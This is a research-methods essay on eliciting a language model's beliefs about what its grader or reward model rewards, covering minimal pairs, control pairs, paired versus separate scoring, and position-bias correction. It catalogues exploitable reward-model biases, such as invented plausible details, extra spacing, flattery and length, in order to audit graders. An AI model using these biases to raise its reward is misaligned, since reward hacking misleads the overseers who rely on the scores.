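A script that renames variables doesn't need this correction. Running it forwards and then backwards should restore the original program exactly, which is a useful test of the script.

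### From variable names to admissions of failure

Even a very clean edit, such as replacing snake_case with camelCase, has side effects. It makes the example program six characters shorter and breaks Python's usual convention. A model that predicts a lower score for the camelCase version may believe that the grader penalizes capitals inside names, or that it penalizes unconventional code. Making the same edit in JavaScript, where camelCase is the convention, would help distinguish the two beliefs.

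Length is harder to vary alone because longer answers usually contain more content. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes the *isolated effect* of a feature, with the rest of the text held fixed, from its *natural effect*, which includes whatever usually accompanies the feature. For length, the isolated effect is the effect of padding, while the natural effect includes that of the extra information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models score longer answers higher when the added text is informative, so some of the relationship between length and reward is legitimate.

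Someone looking for a flaw in the grader wants the isolated effect, while someone predicting how training will change a model's answers may want the natural one. The isolated effect can also be hard to interpret. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is unclear what the effect of optimism alone would mean. Padding has a similar problem. He and colleagues, for example, pad "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with a second sentence that starts "In other words" and repeats the point. A grader that scores this version lower may be penalising repetition, not length. Lengthening the answers in several ways, such as repetition, slower explanation and relevant extra detail, would show whether the effect depends on the method.

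The edit should keep length steady unless length is the feature being tested. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes an instruction to make a vague answer precise while keeping roughly the same length by going deeper into one aspect.

Flattery can change both the tone of an answer and its claims. A sycophancy-detection prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026) flags an answer if it flatters the user or agrees with something false the user said. That may be sensible for an audit, but a minimal pair has to separate the two. One pair could add "What a thoughtful question" to one answer and leave every claim alone. Another could keep the tone neutral and change only whether the answer accepts the user's mistake. The compliment also makes the answer longer, so the answer it is compared with needs a neutral sentence of the same length. This matters because, according to work cited in *Reward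 Bias Substitution*, a model optimized to exploit a reward model's bias toward either length or sycophancy also comes to show more of the other.

An honest admission of failure is the hardest of these features to isolate. Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug and admits it. If the researcher pairs this answer with one that fixes the bug and reports success, the comparison mostly measures the value of fixing the bug. It is better to keep the broken code and change only the report, but then the report becomes false. No edit can change the admission while keeping both the outcome and the honesty of the answer the same.

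The solution is to write four versions, pairing working and broken code with each of the two reports, because a single pair cannot show whether the model expects the grader to check the report or respond only to how it sounds. If the model expects the grader to check, it will predict a penalty for admitting failure when the code works and a bonus when the code is broken. If it expects the grader to respond only to how the report sounds, it will predict the same penalty in both cases.

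### Control pairs

A model's reply may also change just because the model is sensitive to any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

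They recommend comparing each targeted edit with an irrelevant one of the same size. Size matters because the share of changed answers on one of their questions rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the text. When they applied this control to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes the test stricter than it should be, so a null result doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. For the Python pair, a suitable irrelevant edit would replace the three variable names with different snake_case names.

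Identical pairs are another useful control. If the researcher shows the model the same program twice and it consistently picks one copy, the cause must be something like the order of presentation. With separate scores, the equivalent is to ask about the same program repeatedly and see how much the predictions vary. But identical pairs can't replace irrelevant edits. Yang and colleagues found 14 effects larger than the variation between repeated samples, but 12 of them disappeared when the comparison was with paraphrases instead.

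*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reward model with pairs of answers placed under an unrelated question, each pair labelled a tie because neither answer was useful. A researcher could use the same method as a different kind of control by putting the two programs under a request for a soup recipe. If the language model still predicts a higher score for the snake_case program, it may expect the grader to reward that style regardless of the task. A real grader might do that, so the researcher should check the grader's actual scores rather than assume a tie.

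Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature guards against mistaking a reward model's general preference for edited or unedited text for a preference about the feature. He and colleagues trained a model to propose explanations for a reward model's scores, then tested each explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models involved. More passed in one direction, so a researcher who tests only additions will accept some features that would fail the removal test.

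Edits in both directions also make small effects easier to detect. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and asked Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. But when they coded each swap's direction as +1 or −1 and looked at the model's probabilities, they found that changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5.

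Finally, the set should include features that the grader is known to penalise. Deleting the last line of the Python program stops it from printing anything, and a model that doesn't predict a lower score for that version probably hasn't understood the question. Subtler penalties are useful too. In early tests by Wang and colleagues, small spelling errors lowered Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 0.40 on average, and doubled words by 0.76.

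### Where candidate features come from

Many candidate features come from earlier complaints about graders, for example that they favour length, confident wording or bullet points. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) edits answers along a preset list of such attributes. A preset list includes only features that somebody already suspected, so more recent work uses language models to search for others.

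Wang and colleagues gave a language model several answers to the same prompt with their rewards, and asked what the high-scoring ones had in common. They tested each suggestion on edited pairs, kept the most promising, asked for variations, and repeated the process. A feature counted as a bias only if it raised the reward while making the answer worse, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them replicated on new prompts.

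Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher reward to text with three spaces between words. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer. Typos and doubled words lowered the reward, but extra spacing, tried next, raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41 and won only 3% of the judge's comparisons. More worryingly, adding invented but plausible details to answers about events that never happened raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

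The search cannot find every bias. In the researchers' tests with planted biases, it worked best when some sampled answers had the feature and others lacked it. It can also describe a bias too narrowly. The search found only that fake quotations from officials raised the reward, and the invented-details result came from a manual follow-up.

He and colleagues found six potential biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, formal wording, repeating the user's details back to them, and precise statements of uncertainty. To test whether these findings were useful, they trained the reward model on pairs that put such features into the worse answer. Its score on a test of resistance to exploitation rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The features therefore seem to matter, although most of the improvement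 came from having more data.

### Biases that persist across reward models

Fein and colleagues audited an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones, including Skywork-V2-8B. Some biases were specific to one model, while others appeared in all five.

All five reward models had a length bias, but not in the same direction. To keep correctness fixed, the researchers used school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, a longer correct answer of about 477, and an incorrect answer of about 184. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer ones chose it less often when it was long, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the bias toward long answers. A language model that assumes reward models favour long answers would therefore be wrong about some current ones.

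The bias against hedging was more uniform. Starting an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" made the reward models 22.6% less accurate on average at choosing a correct answer over an incorrect one. When both answers were wrong, all five favoured the one without the hedge. The finding that RM-Mistral-7B rewards statements of uncertainty does not necessarily conflict with this, because the example He and colleagues give is a claim of "80–90% confidence", which sounds more expert than doubtful. A study of "hedging" therefore has to specify the wording.

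In the audit, the researchers measured sycophancy by keeping the candidate answers the same and adding a suggestion from the user, either right or wrong, to the prompt. They included only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
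| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. The same method failed for sycophancy because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. The audit also found that scores depended on the correct option's position in a multiple-choice list, and the researchers could partly correct this bias too.

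### Using a reward model as the answer key

If the reward model is open, a researcher can get the correct answers to the questions about it by scoring both versions in every pair. The language model being questioned should have been trained against that same reward model. Otherwise the test measures how well it can predict the scores of a reward model it never trained against, not what it learned from its own training.

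Flaws in the edits matter less when the researcher only wants to check whether the language model predicts reward correctly. If changing the variable names also made the program six characters shorter, the reward model's scores reflect both changes, and the language model should take both into account. The researcher can still check its prediction against those scores. But the researcher needs pairs that differ only in the suspected feature to say which feature the belief is about.

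Automated searches look for features that raise the reward, so a language model that always picked the version with the added feature would score perfectly on a test built only from these features. Including features that lower the reward or leave it unchanged prevents this. As Wang and colleagues note, a model may also never pick up a bias if its own answers rarely contain the feature, and few models ever write three spaces between words. A wrong prediction about triple spacing is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has beliefs about more ordinary features.

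The most useful pairs are ones where the reward model scores the worse answer higher. A model that just reports which answer it considers better will do well on most pairs, since reward models usually score better answers higher. But it will fail on pairs where one answer adds invented details, which Skywork-V2-8B rewards and a good judge dislikes. If a model trained against Skywork-V2-8B correctly predicts that the answer with invented details will score higher, its own view of quality cannot explain the prediction.

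## Whether side-by-side comparison reveals a preference or exaggerates it

Even a well-built minimal pair can mislead if showing the two answers together changes the reward the model expects for them. The two Python programs differ only in their variable names, so showing them side by side draws attention to the names. A model that picks snake_case may already expect it to earn slightly more reward, a difference that rounding would hide if the model scored each program separately. Or it may have had no expectation about variable names until it saw the programs together.

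The argument for paired choices is that separate scores can miss small effects. When two answers appear side by side, the difference is plain and the model can act on it. On this view, the comparison reveals a belief the model already had, so choices are a better way to elicit it.

The argument against paired choices is that contrast makes a model more sensitive to any difference, whether or not it matters. Pairing the answers makes the names more prominent, and the model has to pick one answer even if it has no preference. The researcher then records a belief about the grader that the model did not hold.

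The two sides disagree about whether the extra sensitivity of side-by-side comparison reflects real preferences. The available studies test this on models that judge quality, not on models that report what they believe their own graders reward.

### Differences that scores miss

Scores hide some differences that a model can detect. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) contains 403 pairs of answers to users with long conversation histories. One answer in each pair used the history properly, and the other contained one deliberate mistake. In one example, a user insists on a fully online degree but later accepts a hybrid course, and the flawed answer still looks only for online programmes. Five models from 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each answer alone from 1 to 5 and also chose between the two. They scored the good answer higher in 63.0% of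 pairs and gave both answers the same score in 35.9%, but when choosing between the two, they picked the good answer 89.0% of the time.

That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of choices, because it counts tied scores as errors. Scores put the flawed answer ahead in only about 1% of pairs, while the models chose it in 11%. If a coin flip settled every tie, scores would be right in about 81% of pairs, and choices would still be more accurate, but by 8 points instead of 26. Some of the wrong choices came from the order of the answers, which changed the pick in 9.5% of pairs, but in about 6% of pairs the models chose the flawed answer in both orders. Side-by-side comparison mostly turned ties into correct choices, but it also produced some consistent errors that were absent from the scores.

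A finer scale does not necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 (August 2025) scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs, its scores tied 59.8% of the time, while its direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores tied although a separate reference rating favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and it agreed with the reference rating 78.5% of the time. Agreement rose from 66.3% where the reference ratings were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. If GPT-5 had been inventing preferences, it would have agreed about half the time regardless of the gap between the ratings.

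*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a similar advantage when a judge ranks whole systems instead of single answers. With scores, the reliability of one judge's ranking levelled off between 0.60 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect, no matter how many test items it saw. With choices, even the lower bounds of the estimates were 0.82 and 0.93. But reliability is weaker evidence than accuracy, because a judge that always favoured the longer answer would also be very reliable.

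### Differences that should not matter

Scores and side-by-side choices can diverge widely. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) audited six models that judge speech quality, adding a second of silence to both ends of 80 clips. One judge, UniSRM (2026), gave 86% of the clips the same score with and without the silence, and its average score changed by only 0.01 on a scale from 1 to 5. But when UniSRM compared the two versions directly, it chose the padded clip only 7% of the time.

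UniSRM may have had a mild preference against silence that its whole-number scores were too coarse to show, or the comparison may have created that preference. Its written explanations do not show which, since only about 1% of them mentioned the padding. The pattern did not hold for Gemini-2.5-pro (2025), whose scores were more sensitive than its choices. It scored the padded clips about half a point higher out of 10, but its choices split almost evenly, with many ties.

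In the same study, 15 people compared some of the clips, which gives a rough check on whether the choices were exaggerated. The figures below count a tie as half a win.

| Clip | Share preferring it: people | Share preferring it: judges |
|---|---|---|
| Louder version | 61% | 58% |
| Wordier version with the same meaning | 55% | 71% |
| Sad delivery instead of neutral | 22% | 40% |

If these listeners were the grader, the judges' choices would overstate the grader's preference for wordier speech, understate its dislike of sad delivery, and roughly match its preference on loudness. The judges were assessing quality, not predicting what these listeners would say, and the panel heard only 12 to 18 pairs of each kind. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that side-by-side comparison inflates every preference.

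The main evidence that side-by-side comparison exaggerates a preference comes from judgments of text. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers a judge model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. When the judge compared the answers again, it switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When it scored each answer separately, the order of the scores switched in only 9%. The four judges were Llama and Qwen models released in 2024, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, did little better than the smallest.

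Another of the study's tests suggests that coarseness alone does not explain the scores' low switching rate. The researchers paired answers that followed all three formatting instructions in a prompt with answers that broke one, two or three of them, and made the defective answers more assertive. The scores still identified the better answer about as often as before, so they were fine enough to register a broken instruction. Choices became much less accurate, especially when the defective answer broke only one or two instructions. The judges had been instructed to consider only formatting, so choosing the defective answer was an error by the standard they were given.

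It is less clear how much of the 35% came from tone, because the researchers did not compare these rewrites with neutral paraphrases. The judges switched even though the two answers came from different chatbots and differed in many ways, so their sensitivity to tone did not depend on tone being the only difference.

### When comparison helps and when it hurts

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better format depends on the kind of pair. They used 1,131 ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers and 319 adversarial ones, in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked better but didn't follow it. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier.

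| Judge | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: choices | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52 | 36 | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 78 | 55 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78 | 68 | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 86 | 52 | 69 |

GPT-3.5-turbo's 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so surface polish systematically biased its choices. For GPT-4o the gap on adversarial pairs shrank to 2 points, which suggests that stronger models may be less vulnerable. On ordinary pairs, rounding probably explains part of the advantage of choices, because the researchers weighted the scores by their probabilities only on the adversarial set.

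Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it picked. For example, one prompt asked for a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence. The judge noted that "Spinach It To Win" might sound exaggerated, but still preferred it to the headline that people had chosen. In cases like these, the judge noticed the flaw in the more attractive answer but gave it too little weight when comparing the two side by side.

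Having the judge analyse each answer separately before choosing reduced the problem. On the adversarial pairs, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% and that of the small Llama-3.1-8B from 49% to 71%. Asking only for an explanation before the choice did not help, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 63%. A researcher studying reward beliefs could borrow the method by asking the model how its grader would treat each Python program alone, and only then which program the grader would prefer. If the preference for snake_case disappeared, it probably depended on the contrast between the two programs.

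### Picking a winner when there is none

The objection that a model has to pick is partly about wording, since a researcher can always allow ties. But models seldom use the option. Tripathi and colleagues gave their judges pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, as an automatic check confirmed. The judges could answer "tie", and did so in 2–7% of pairs. Their scores tied in 85–93%. (The study describes weighting scores by their probabilities, which would almost never produce exact ties, so these figures presumably come from rounded scores.)

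In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 similarly picked winners in pairs where neither its own scores nor the reference ratings showed a difference, even though it had recovered many real differences elsewhere. The published figures give only a lower bound on how often this happened. Both measures tied in about 520 of the 7,000 pairs, and GPT-5 called so few ties overall in side-by-side comparison that it must have picked a winner in at least 60% of those 520.

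Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied the same mismatch by repeating each judgment 50 times. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (2025), compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks and also scored each answer out of 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet when the models compared the answers directly, only about 14% of their verdicts differed from the most common one. Yagubyan concludes that choices amplify weak or nonexistent differences.

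The data don't quite establish this. The scores did not differ significantly in a test across all 29 tasks, but one answer's lead on some tasks can cancel the other's lead elsewhere, so the test doesn't show that the answers to any particular task were equal. The consistency of the choices also has two possible explanations and fits both equally well. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points from run to run. With that much noise in each impression, Thurstone's formula predicts that a gap of 0.36 points would produce the less common choice about a third of the time, but GPT-4.1-mini made that choice 14% of the time. Comparison may have removed about 60% of the noise, which would mean that choices reveal a real difference more clearly, or it may have made the gap seem about two and a half times as large, which would be exaggeration.

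Arbitrary picks are less harmful than they look. Suppose a model has no belief about variable names and picks at random. Over many pairs, with the order balanced, snake_case will win about half the time, and the researcher will correctly conclude that there is no effect. In Yagubyan's data, the verdict often changed between runs when the score gap was close to zero, which is roughly what random guessing would produce. A false preference appears only if the model consistently breaks ties in the same direction. This is a real risk for the Python pair, because the model considers snake_case better style and could use that to break ties.

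### When a model's scores and choices conflict

The two formats sometimes contradict each other even when neither shows a tie. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues still found conflicts in 15–29% of pairs across four judges from 2024 when they used finer, probability-weighted scores. For GPT-4o, the finer scores reduced conflicts only from 28% to 23%. With whole-number scores, Llama-3.1-8B had conflicts in 30% of pairs, while a version with extra training in mathematical reasoning had them in 59%. Finer scores reduced that version's rate only to 49%. These rates overstate how often the two formats pick opposite winners, because they also count pairs where the scores clearly differ but the choice is a tie. The researchers recorded a tie whenever reversing the order of the answers changed the verdict.

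Scores can be distorted too, so when a score and a choice conflict, the score is not necessarily the model's real opinion. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a prompt lists the possible scores with a description of each, models tend to favour scores at particular places in the list. When one prompt asks for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also shifts the results. In Yagubyan's study, 45% of the variation in scores was noise between repeated runs. A conflict therefore shows that at least one reply is a poor guide to what the model expects, but not which one. For beliefs about reward, a researcher who can run the grader on the pair can use it to settle which is right.

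### An error in a judge may be the right answer about a grader

Tripathi and colleagues recommend separate scores for tasks such as checking whether an answer follows instructions. This is reasonable for someone who wants a fair judge. A judge that prefers an assertive answer to an equally good plain one has made a mistake, because it was not supposed to assess tone.

The sensitivity to assertiveness that made the 2024 judges unreliable may be exactly what a researcher hopes to find when asking what the grader favours. The grader may well reward assertiveness, like the five reward models that Fein and colleagues found to be biased against hedging. A language model trained against one of them would be correct to predict that the assertive answer will win.

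Research on social bias already treats susceptibility as the signal. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with a standard test on which GPT-4 looked almost unbiased. It correctly replied that it lacked enough information on 98% of the ambiguous questions. They then had it write profiles of a Black and a White job candidate and recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often sent the Black candidate to the secretarial job. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, decisions of this kind leaned in a consistent direction for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The tasks left little room for a neutral answer, but arbitrary assignments would have averaged out, so the lean needs some other explanation. (The two tests differ in subject as well as format, so the contrast between them doesn't isolate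 the effect of comparison.)

Bai and colleagues did not need to know whether GPT-4 held a prior belief, because a biased recommendation is harmful whatever caused it. The analogy is limited because a model's report about its grader has to reflect that grader. A model trained only against unit tests may also choose the assertive answer, perhaps because people tend to find confident writing persuasive, and its reply would look the same as a correct report about a grader that rewards assertiveness. This susceptibility is evidence of a belief about reward only if it varies with what the particular grader rewards.

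Suppose a reward model always scores the snake_case program 0.3 points higher. A language model that chooses snake_case in 100 pairs out of 100 is right every time, and the result is exaggerated only if the researcher takes the 100% as a sign that variable names matter a great deal. If the grader is instead a pass/fail test suite, any consistent choice indicates a preference that the grader does not have.

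The better format depends on how the researcher will use the reply. Paired choices suit a search for flaws in a reward model that takes little compute to run, because each suspected feature can be checked with a few hundred scores, and missing a flaw is worse than checking a false alarm. False alarms are more expensive when people do the grading, because checking them means paying for new ratings. Paired choices are less suitable for predicting how hard training will push a model toward snake_case, because that requires the size of the effect, which side-by-side choices measure poorly.

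### Telling a revealed preference from an exaggerated one

A tie option is the simplest safeguard, but its wording matters. He et al. used a prompt similar to a question about a grader. It describes a scoring rule, asks which of two answers should score higher under that rule alone, and tells the model to ignore its own preferences. It also tells the model to answer "tie" if the answers are about equal under the rule or if the rule gives too little evidence to separate them. For beliefs about reward, it would be better to offer two options, "my grader would score these the same" and "I can't tell", because only the first is a belief about the grader.

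Models can also overuse the "tie" option. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reports that some older models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, answered "tie" about 90% of the time or more, which left nothing to analyse. So a researcher should first test the option on pairs that the grader scores equally and on pairs that it scores clearly differently. If a model almost never answers "tie" on the equal pairs, its picks on new pairs are weak evidence of whether the grader would score the two answers differently.

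Asking how strong the preference is helps show how large the difference is. The model could give the probability that the grader prefers the first program, or the number of points by which its score would be higher. Landesberg compared ways of getting a probability from a judge and found that asking for it directly gave an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for the probabilities it assigned to the words "A" and "B". Side-by-side comparison can still exaggerate graded replies, as Hsee and Zhang's study of predicted happiness showed, but a researcher can check them against the grader's real score differences across many features. If the model doubles every difference, the researcher can correct for this by dividing by two. Uneven exaggeration is a bigger problem. If the model inflates conspicuous features such as formatting but not subtle ones such as invented details, it would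 put the features in the wrong order of importance.

Pairs with an irrelevant edit, such as a different set of snake_case names, show how strongly the model favors one version when it should have no preference. The feature doesn't distinguish the two versions, so the researcher asks each question repeatedly, in both orders, and measures how far the choices depart from an even split. If the model picks the same version 80% of the time in a typical irrelevant pair, then picking snake_case 80% of the time in a single target pair is very weak evidence that it prefers snake_case. But a consistent lean toward snake_case across many target pairs would still be evidence, because the leans in irrelevant pairs have no shared direction.

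*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined the claim that judges favour their own answers by comparing each judge's votes with those in a matched control group, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the control, half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

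The most direct test of the attention argument is to stop the feature from being the only difference. The researcher can vary the names, the presence of a comment and the spacing independently, so that each pair differs in a random selection of these features (market researchers call this kind of design conjoint analysis). A regression then separates their contributions:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \beta_{n}\,d_{n} + \beta_{c}\,d_{c} + \beta_{s}\,d_{s}$$

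Here $P(A)$ is the probability that the model chooses program A, and the subscripts stand for names, comment and spacing. Each $d$ is 1 if only program A has the feature, −1 if only program B has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. The coefficient $\beta_{n}$ measures how strongly the model expects the grader to favour snake_case.

If the model is reporting a fixed difference in expected reward, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that $\beta_{n}$ should be the same whether the names are the only difference between the answers or one of several. If the minimal pair created the preference by drawing attention to the names, $\beta_{n}$ should shrink when the answers also differ in other ways. These additional differences may also make the comparisons noisier, which would shrink all the coefficients together. The researcher should therefore include a feature that the grader reliably rewards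 and check whether $\beta_{n}$ falls by a larger fraction than that feature's coefficient.

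## Position, order and consistency of choices

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a researcher shows a model two programs and always puts the snake_case one first. If the model tends to choose whichever program comes first, it will seem to believe that the grader rewards snake_case. Collecting more replies in the same order will strengthen this false impression.

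### Bias, randomness and real preference

A model's verdict may change when the answers swap places because position affects the verdict, or because the model is unsure and its verdict varies between replies. Suppose a model has no position bias and picks snake_case in 64% of its replies. Two of its replies will disagree 46% of the time, whether or not the order changed between them. The *flip rate*, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order does, therefore reflects both position bias and randomness.

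A researcher can separate the two by asking each question again in the same order as well as with the answers swapped. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 models as judges of chatbot answers and repeated the questions for 17 of them. The table shows some of the results. Position bias here is the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half, and repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect.

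| Model | Position bias | Flip rate | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not measured | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.958 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.888 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 0.123 | 0.935 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.992 |

Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B have nearly the same flip rate, but for different reasons. Qwen gives almost identical verdicts when the same order is repeated, so the order must be causing its flips. Minimax's verdicts are less repeatable, and its flips largely cancel out, so it has little overall preference for either position.

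Qwen's position-bias figure of 0.192 probably also reflects how often it declared ties, because if every comparison had a winner, a flip rate of 0.189 could move the first answer's share of wins by at most about 0.095. The audit covers models released up to March 2026, with their reasoning switched off or cut to a minimum.

Repeating a question can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies because the service that relayed questions to the models had stored their earlier replies. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed to have no randomness.

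A real preference can also look like position bias. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, and that 24 of the 29 showed significant position bias. The 21 of 29 count is informative about position bias if the better answer was equally likely to come first or second. But on any one question, a model will also consistently choose the first answer if that answer is better. Only asking the question with the answers in both orders can separate the two explanations.

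### Why minimal pairs suffer most

Suppose that a model's log-odds of choosing the first answer equal the difference in reward it expects between the first and second answers, plus a fixed position bias of 0.8. If it expects one answer to earn 3 units more reward than the other, it picks the better answer 98% of the time when that answer comes first and 90% when it comes second. If it expects a difference of only 0.3, the figures are 75% and 38%. The same bias shifts the result by 8 percentage points in the first case and 37 in the second, and only in the second case does the model usually pick the worse answer when that answer comes first.

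Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 models and found that swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict more often when the answers were closer in quality. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The share of pairs with conflicting verdicts in the two orders rose from 7% on the easy set to 25% on the hard set for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 14% to 44% for GPT-5-Chat. For people it rose from 15% to 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

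In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured closeness more directly, using school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 96% of the pairs ranked farthest apart and 66% of those ranked closest together.

Even the answers in the hard set differ from each other in many ways. Two programs that differ only in their variable names probably have even closer expected rewards, so position will matter more in the choice between them. But some minimal pairs (answers that differ in only one feature) are not close in reward. For example, adding invented details to an answer raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward considerably.

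### Estimating the effect from both orders

Because the bias favours one program in one order and the other program in the other order, a researcher can cancel it. Let $f$ be the effect of snake_case on the log-odds and $k$ the bias toward the first position. Then

$$L_{\text{first}} = f + k \qquad\qquad L_{\text{second}} = f - k$$

where $L_{\text{first}}$ is the log-odds of choosing the snake_case program when it comes first, and $L_{\text{second}}$ is the log-odds of choosing it when it comes second. Half the sum of the two is the effect, and half the difference is the bias.

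For example, suppose the model picks snake_case 80% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The log-odds are $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ and $\ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$, so

$$f = \frac{1.39 - 0.20}{2} = 0.59 \qquad\qquad k = \frac{1.39 + 0.20}{2} = 0.79$$

An effect of 0.59 means the model would choose snake_case 64% of the time if position had no influence. The position bias is larger than this effect, so the model chooses snake_case less than half the time when it comes second. If each percentage comes from 100 independent replies, the 95% interval for the effect is about 0.28 to 0.91, which corresponds to choosing snake_case 57% to 71% of the time.

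Averaging the two percentages gives 62.5%, which is close enough here, but with a strong bias, averaging almost erases the effect. If the bias were 4.7 toward the second position and the effect still 0.59, the model would choose snake_case 1.6% of the time when it came first and 99.5% when it came second. The average is 50.6%, which looks like no preference. A researcher would need a huge number of sampled replies to detect the effect, so it is better to read the model's probabilities for the two options, if they are available.

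A bias that strong is realistic. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of equations to estimate the position bias of models that compare news summaries. Its coefficient is half of $k$, so the value of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a bias of 4.7 toward the second answer. The model's verdict changed with the order in 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, with a bias of about 1.1, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost none.

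Zhang and colleagues also show that the two-order estimate still works when the language model may answer "tie", because in their model of the replies, the tendency to declare ties cancels out of the log-odds of one answer against the other. A researcher who uses only one order cannot separate $f$ from $k$, however many replies they collect.

### Why a bias cannot be carried over from another study

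Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which used chatbot answers instead of summaries. GPT-4o-mini favored the second answer on the summaries, but the first in Yagubyan's tally. These studies used different prompts as well as different material, so they don't show which of the two affects the bias.

Brocai and Becker give a cleaner comparison because they tested the same models on two collections of texts. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the school reading texts but in only 3% for student essays. Both Ministral models they tested reversed in the same way, while the small Gemma-3-4B always favoured the first text. A researcher who wants to correct for a model's position bias therefore needs to measure it on the same pairs, and with the same question, as the effect being studied,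 instead of using a figure from elsewhere.

A researcher studying one model's beliefs about its reward can't switch to a less biased model, as someone who only needs a good judge could. If the model nearly always picks the second answer and its probabilities aren't available, asking it to score each answer separately may be the only practical format.

### When the additive model fails

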